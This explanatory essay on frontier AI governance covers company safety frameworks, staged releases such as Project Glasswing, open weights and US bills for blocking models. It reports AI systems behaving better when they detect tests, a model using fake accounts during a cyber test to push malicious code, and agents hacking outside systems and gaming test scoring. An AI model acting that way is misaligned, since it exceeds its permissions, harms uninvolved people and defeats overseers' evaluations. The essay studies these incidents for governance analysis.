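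The reasoning is somewhat persuasive for one company but much less so for the industry. If five developers each pose an independent 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, the total yearly risk is 1 - 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls only to about 7.8%, so each can argue that stopping alone achieves little. If all five accept that argument, the full 9.6% remains. Anthropic's policy adds a check by requiring both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve the risk report when a decision to proceed depends heavily on the risks that rivals pose.

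OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, this condition requires very little, and the decision depends largely on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

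Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections. All three companies have therefore made some of their promises to act on dangerous models depend in part on whether their competitors act too.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which covers the chance that a model with harmful aims of its own sabotages the company's work or causes a catastrophe later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

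Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk is low because the models probably lack strong abilities they could use covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Its reviewers gave much less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training.

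Each more capable model weakens the part of the argument that relies on limited ability. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

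METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's February report. METR found that the report's staff survey was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". These reviews gave readers a much better idea of how strong the evidence was, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, not METR, make the final decision.

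### When the model recognises the test

An if-then commitment depends on a test that can show when its condition has been met. Such a test is difficult to design if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

In a test it reported in August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

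Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models got better at recognising evaluations. A company could reasonably relax its controls if training solved the problem, but not if the models recognised the test, because it would then have learned little about how they will behave in ordinary use.

Suppose 10% of new models have a harmful tendency, safe models always pass a test for it, and harmful models pass only when they detect that they are being tested. If harmful models detect the test 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to about 1%. If they detect it 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 8%.

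One response is to apply a safeguard whenever the company cannot rule out a danger, as several developers did in 2025 with their biological filters. This approach works well for a filter that most users never notice. It is much harder to apply to the promise to stop, because a company that stopped whenever it could not rule out misalignment might never resume.

### When nobody listed the danger

A company must identify a threat before it can commit to safeguards against it, and companies disagree about which threats to include. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He accepted that society must deal with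 many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

The law partly reversed OpenAI's choice. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is on the European Commission's list of systemic risks. A regulator's list can therefore lead a company to cover a risk it had left out, although regulators can overlook risks too.

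More surprisingly, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, even though the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic acted sensibly without a specific promise, which is evidence that good judgement can fill a gap in a framework. But if the company had decided not to restrict the model, the public would have had no commitment to point to.

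### When the safeguard is not ready

Both OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its framework, written sixteen months earlier, did not specify safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI confined the work to more secure environments, which fell short of a halt. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had critical capabilities. But a safety margin is supposed to make it matter less whether a capability has been confirmed or only not ruled out.

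Anthropic's case concerned its threshold for automated research. The threshold would be met either if the pace of progress doubled and seemed likely to accelerate further, or if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Under the definition as revised in July, progress at a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

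Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

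Using a forecast was sensible because test scores show progress only after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for them would act late. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to check the decision. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Crossing the threshold for pace of progress did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats. Some of this work was already under way, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. Anthropic's firmest promises, those to delay, apply only to "highly capable" models that meet the same threshold, and the company does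 not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest release at the time, to have met it.

A safeguard can also fail after a company has adopted it. The August risk report disclosed a gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Companies that make if-then commitments need to check regularly that their safeguards work, as well as whether their models have reached the capabilities that require them.

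### Can companies rewrite their own promises?

Companies can revise these promises, and Anthropic has done so. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Critics see such revisions as companies changing rules that have become inconvenient.

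Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of biological misuse, which would more likely come from many users getting past the filters. It also found that the three-month deadline led to rushed tests and that longer intervals allowed better ones. Both explanations are plausible, but a company that had simply found its rules too hard to follow could have given the same ones, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the difference.

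The more general reply is that nobody can write good rules for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and in version 2 it had already warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. The board must approve every change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes. It also promises a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures.

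Even some critics prefer that a company weaken its commitments openly rather than quietly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but approved of its honesty in admitting this before a crisis. OpenAI can defend its clause on rivals in a similar way, since it must announce any reduction in its safeguards.

Publicity makes a weakened promise easier to notice, but it doesn't protect anyone who relied on the old one. A rival that took on a burdensome safeguard because Anthropic had promised to do the same gets no compensation when Anthropic changes its mind. The replies therefore give good reason to let promises change, but little reason to let the company that made them decide alone. In its own policy, Anthropic comes close to conceding this by recommending that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier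 developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

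## Releasing a model in stages

Whoever decides that a model is safe enough, the decision is easier if it does not have to cover every user and every function at once. Staged release means giving a model first to a few users and then to more, with checks between the steps. If a problem appears early, fewer people have been exposed to it and the developer can usually go back. A full sequence has five steps, though developers often merge or skip some:

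| Step | Who can use the model | What should be known before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own agents | Agents keep within their permissions as their number and access grow, according to logs that people outside the project have read |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators | What the model can do with its safeguards off, and how hard it is to get dangerous help with them on |
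| Trusted users | Vetted organisations | How often the model fails in real work, and whether the people who must prepare for wider release have had time to do so |
| Limited functions | The public, with dangerous functions blocked | Whether the blocks hold against real attackers, and how many harmless requests they stop |
| General access | The public, with few blocks | Which result would send the model back a step |

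Trusted users can show a developer many of a model's ordinary mistakes but almost nothing about misuse, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to misuse it. If one user in 100,000 would attempt an attack, fifty vetted organisations will probably include no such user, while a million members of the public will include about ten. A trial among partners that turns up no misuse is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe to release to the public. Testers whose job is to break the safeguards provide better evidence.

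### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

Medicine has used a similar sequence for decades. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take a new drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers test whether the drug seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval because some are too rare to show up in trials.

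AI developers could copy two features of drug approval. Before a trial, researchers write down what result will count as success, and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. With a frontier model, the developer usually chooses the tests, judges the results and sets the release date.

Models differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison between staged release and clinical trials. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run thousands of copies, and an agent with enough access might copy itself to another server. A drug harms mainly the patient, who agreed to the risk, but an AI-assisted cyberattack harms people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Finally, a drug company sells the molecule it tested, while an AI developer keeps changing the model's filters and tools.

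### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The most important case of staged release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

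Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws. Project Glasswing began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and feared that some would release them carelessly, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It also planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. By early June the project had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

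On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic was now staging functions as well as users, since the public got the model's general abilities without its hacking skills. (Anthropic later suspended access to both models for a time, and the US government placed restrictions on its models that June.)

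Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before the release, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. That result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one success in about 330 hours. At that rate, if 1,000 equally skilled attackers each spent ten hours trying, they would succeed about 30 times. Anthropic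 accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

The timing is harder to assess from outside. On 22 May, in a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it judged its own safeguards ready. They may have been nearly finished on 22 May, but Anthropic made the decision itself and had a commercial interest in the outcome.

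### What defenders gained and the public gave up

Organisations that could repair their own code gained the most. In the first weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, since the browser version changed and the effort may have too, but the repairs are a real benefit however the two models compare.

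Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, gained much less. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they had no time to write patches. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably undercounted the patches. Even so, the nine weeks before Fable 5's release were shorter than those 90 days.

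The backlog was still large in late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings, about a tenth of which had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. At the average pace of the project's first 20 weeks, fixing the latter group would take about four more years. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which would shorten that to about two years. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but the counts come from Anthropic's records. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

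In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic public relations move and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but Epoch AI found the public evidence on this unclear. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but it does not explain why Anthropic's dashboard and ledger disagree.

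Open-source projects lacked people to check and repair flaws, so more time alone would not have solved the patching problem. A restricted stage is more useful if someone pays for that work while it lasts. Anthropic had donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its model. Companies working on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7.

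The public waited nine weeks for a model that could do far more than find software flaws. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose that example for its launch, so it is not typical, but some useful work clearly came later than it could have. Anthropic also decided which organisations could join the project, and those outside it had to defend themselves with weaker tools than its members had.

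Even after the release, Anthropic routed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including those from ordinary researchers, because it was not sure that narrow filters were enough. Suppose the public holds a million sessions, 5% of them trigger the switch, and one session in 10,000 is malicious (an invented figure). Then 50,000 sessions get the weaker model, and at most 100 of them are malicious. Each false alarm does little harm, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model, and that harm seems worth accepting for protection against a pandemic. Keeping the policy for years would be harder to justify. Anthropic says its safeguards are stricter than ideal and that it wants to narrow them. In October it opened three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work.

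### Controls that loosen: acne prescriptions in Utah

An AI system in Utah now prescribes acne treatments under controls that loosen over three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

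The state limited the possible harm. Nolla Health's system treats only adults, does not handle severe acne, and chooses from a fixed set of treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. But Utah can waive only its own rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke questions whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

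Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If that holds, doctors would disagree with up to 20 of 500 prescriptions, and in the second stage they would find out only after patients had the prescriptions. Two doctors might disagree about as often, so the pilot need not stop, but each decision to loosen review should depend on an error rate as well as a number of patients.

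Can 500 cases reveal a serious harm that occurs once in 10,000? If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 4.9%

If a serious harm occurs in one in 10,000 cases, reviewers checking 500 patients would have about a 95% chance of seeing none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 170. Reviewers would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm even once. If a doctor then checked 50 prescriptions a week for a year, the sample would have only a 23% chance of including a case of the harm.

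The cases may not be independent, either. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so if it misreads one unusual skin condition, it may misread that condition every time. Reviewers would miss the problem if none of the first 500 patients had the condition, but they could find it quickly by testing the software on such cases. Reviewers also see the prescription but may not see its result, such as a bad reaction a week later, so patients need an easy way to report harm.

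For acne cream this uncertainty is acceptable, because most harms would be mild and the state can end the pilot. The same numbers would be much less reassuring for a chatbot with a million sessions a day, where a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would happen about 100 times on the first day. If a single failure could be catastrophic, no number of uneventful cases justifies loosening the controls.

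Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has larger review stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking every renewal after five months and that the state had begun an independent review. A slow first stage is not a failure, because a schedule that loosened on a fixed date regardless of the results would give patients little protection.

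### Harm before release

The AI system in Utah poses no risk to patients until it prescribes something, but a frontier model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to do well on an internal test. Cotra told Axios that even after they had the answers, they kept working on how to understand and manipulate the scoring (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

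The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not think that agent deceived them, but they cannot be sure. They also concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had noticed agents getting out of test environments as early as May.

No rule about who may buy a model would have prevented this, so internal use needs its own stages. A developer could run ten agents without an internet connection, read their logs, and only then allow 1,000 agents or a connection to outside systems. Each increase should count as a new stage, because 1,000 agents working together may do things that ten never try. The danger remains when testing moves outside the developer. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations.

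Cotra calls relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Better security still helps by giving developers time and limiting damage, but they also need to find out why their training produces agents inclined to cheat. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. Investigators would need far more access than outsiders normally get. The Decoder reports that they would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

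### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5, but a developer that takes the last step of publishing a model's weights cannot withdraw them. Others can then remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. Licences offer little protection against misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but researchers in China allegedly adapted one for military purposes.

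*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making openness depend on how safe a developer can show a release to be. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model crossed a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Developers would withhold any model they could not release safely.

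Sandboxes seem safer for the most dangerous models, because each download creates another copy to protect. If 1,000 researchers each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%, and one leak is enough to make the model public. But some research requires the weights themselves, including research on how a model works inside and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

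The first argument for openness is that that research should not depend on a company's permission, because outsiders can find faults that a developer missed. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they don't have to send private data to a company, and no company or government can cut them off overnight, as happened to Fable 5's users. A small hospital could search its own software for flaws without waiting for an invitation to a programme like Glasswing.

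Evidence on the economic benefits is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but software is not the same as AI models. They also report that the code-sharing site GitHub had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and that the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America grew rapidly. These benefits are a good reason to keep ordinary models open, and every unnecessary restriction gives some of them up, but they do not outweigh a substantial risk of a pandemic.

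Before publishing a model's weights, developers can still offer it through their own servers for several months while outside testers try to remove the safeguards from a private copy. They should decide whether to publish based on what the model can do without its safeguards, because some users will have that version soon after release.

Open-weight models also limit how long other developers' restrictions remain useful, since a developer like Anthropic can't control when another company publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If that held for Mythos Preview, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive between September 2026 and February 2028. The estimate is old and the gap varies by task, but defenders should plan for the early end of the range.

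## Who may stop a dangerous model

A developer can halt its own staged release at any point, but it loses sales by doing so, and it may judge the danger differently from the people exposed to it. Legislators therefore have to decide whether a government should be able to stop a model too. A government can hold any of five powers over a model, and they differ in who has to prove what:

| Power | What the government can do | Who bears the burden of proof | If the evidence is unclear |
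|---|---|---|---|
| Require a test | Make a developer test a model or submit it for testing | The government, but only to show that the law covers the model | The developer decides whether to release |
| Publish the result | Make the findings public | The developer, if it wants to keep part of them secret | The public learns that nobody is sure |
| License | Forbid release until an agency approves | The developer, to show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |
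| Block | Forbid a particular release on grounds stated in law | The government, to show that one of the grounds applies | The release goes ahead |
| Withdraw | Take a model already in use off the market | The government, usually to show a serious or urgent danger | People keep using the model |

The last column matters because evidence about frontier models is often unclear. Suppose tests clear 80 of 100 new models and leave 20 in doubt, four of which are dangerous. A licensing agency would hold back all 20, including 16 harmless ones, whereas an agency that had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would allow all 20, including the four dangerous ones. Licensing is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. That is easy to believe of models that might help start a pandemic, but not of models whose worst likely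 failure is bad legal advice. A law could therefore put the burden of proof on developers in the highest risk tier and on the government in all other tiers.

Withdrawing a model is awkward because businesses and hospitals may already depend on it. For emergencies, legislators can let an official act first and prove afterwards that the action was justified. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

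### How aviation divides the powers

Governments use all five powers in aviation, the industry Amodei chose for comparison in June. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses each new aircraft design, and the manufacturer must show that the design meets published standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. Once the design is in service, the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings but cannot ground aircraft.

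Even this system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and it approved a design in which one faulty sensor could make software push the plane's nose down repeatedly. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying. A second crash the following March killed 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and did not lift the grounding for 20 months. A licence protects people only if the agency can check the manufacturer's work, and even a careful agency needs the power to withdraw a licence.

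AI lacks some of the conditions that make aviation licensing work. Engineers know what load a wing must bear, and regulators have decades of accidents to learn from, but nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for a frontier model's behaviour. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, while frontier developers release models every few months. And although a regulator can ground an aircraft, it cannot stop every copy of an open-weight model from running. Aviation is therefore a good argument for giving a regulator several powers, but a weaker one for copying its licences before standards exist.

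### What the US government did in 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the executive branch relied on voluntary agreements and its existing powers. For months, officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI and tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in their position to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

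In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It set up voluntary reviews of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A developer can refuse such a review, so it gives the government none of the five powers.

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the federal government invited developers to a review, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Anthropic suspended access to both models, and Fable 5's users lost it overnight. The suspension was temporary, and by November Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.2. Whether or not the restrictions were wise, no frontier AI law had specified beforehand what would trigger them or what Anthropic would have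 to prove to have them lifted.

By December, the government was in effect approving releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Informal approval, like licensing, puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

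The White House's "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, well before Illinois's audits start in 2028. But auditors can only report a danger, so somebody else must have the authority to act on their reports.

### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal in June for a federal law that would apply to them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the government require tests and would make developers publish the findings, but it would not let the government license or block a model.

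Under this plan, Congress would first give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, permanent legal status, more money and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would make the final decision. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful frontier models in 2023.

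If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. It estimates that there are roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four covered models a year, and CAISI had one team that needed four weeks per model, the team could evaluate 13 of the 20. The other seven, which might include the most dangerous, could be released without evaluation.

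OpenAI's deadline would prevent an understaffed agency from keeping a useful model off the market by failing to finish its work. If the agency missed the deadline, a law could still give it one short extension for models with worrying early results and let the rest be released.

The plan would put some indirect pressure on developers by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had skipped a recognised evaluation, and by keeping developers liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI states the liability rule as a single principle, although the whole plan's effectiveness may depend on it. Liability is also a weak deterrent against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

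### Anthropic's plan for blocking with limits

Anthropic went further in June and wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offered legislators a range of options and suggested they could begin with a lighter version.

In its main option, every covered developer would hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. A government agency would then look for four violations:

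- The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

For the first three violations, the agency would need to show only that nobody had checked the model properly, which is much easier than proving that the model was dangerous. The agency could then seek fines, or stop the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

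Anthropic pairs these powers with safeguards against abuse. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, though a temporary order would be available if catastrophe were imminent. It could act only on the four violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly.

The limit on the agency's judgement has a serious drawback. Intelligence officials might learn that a terrorist group had found a way around a model's filters, while the evaluator, who lacked that information, had judged the model safe. If every report was in order, the agency would have no ground for acting. The fourth violation also concerns models "as deployed", and the usual remedy would stop the developer's next model. That would deter carelessness but come too late if a first release did irreversible harm.

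### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The bill's threshold was $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same numbers, so the more telling criticism is about what the government would have to do once it suspected a model met them.

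*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

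The draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework in other ways. Anthropic had suggested licensing and rating evaluators, and assigning the best ones to developers at random so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

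In June, Anthropic had also opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted a regime at least as rigorous as its strongest proposals. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

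There is a reasonable case for involving a court. American officials must go to court to stop a merger, and few people think this leaves big companies unregulated. But companies planning a large merger must also notify the government and generally wait 30 days, which gives officials time to prepare a case. Without a similar wait for AI models, a developer could release one while the government's lawyers were still writing their petition.

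Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They divide the burden of proof differently:

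| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What release requires | No binding federal safety standard | A licence | Meeting the government's safety standards |
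| Who must prove the case | The government, to block a model | The developer, to get approval | The developer, on the standards; the government, to block a model that seems too dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. They introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

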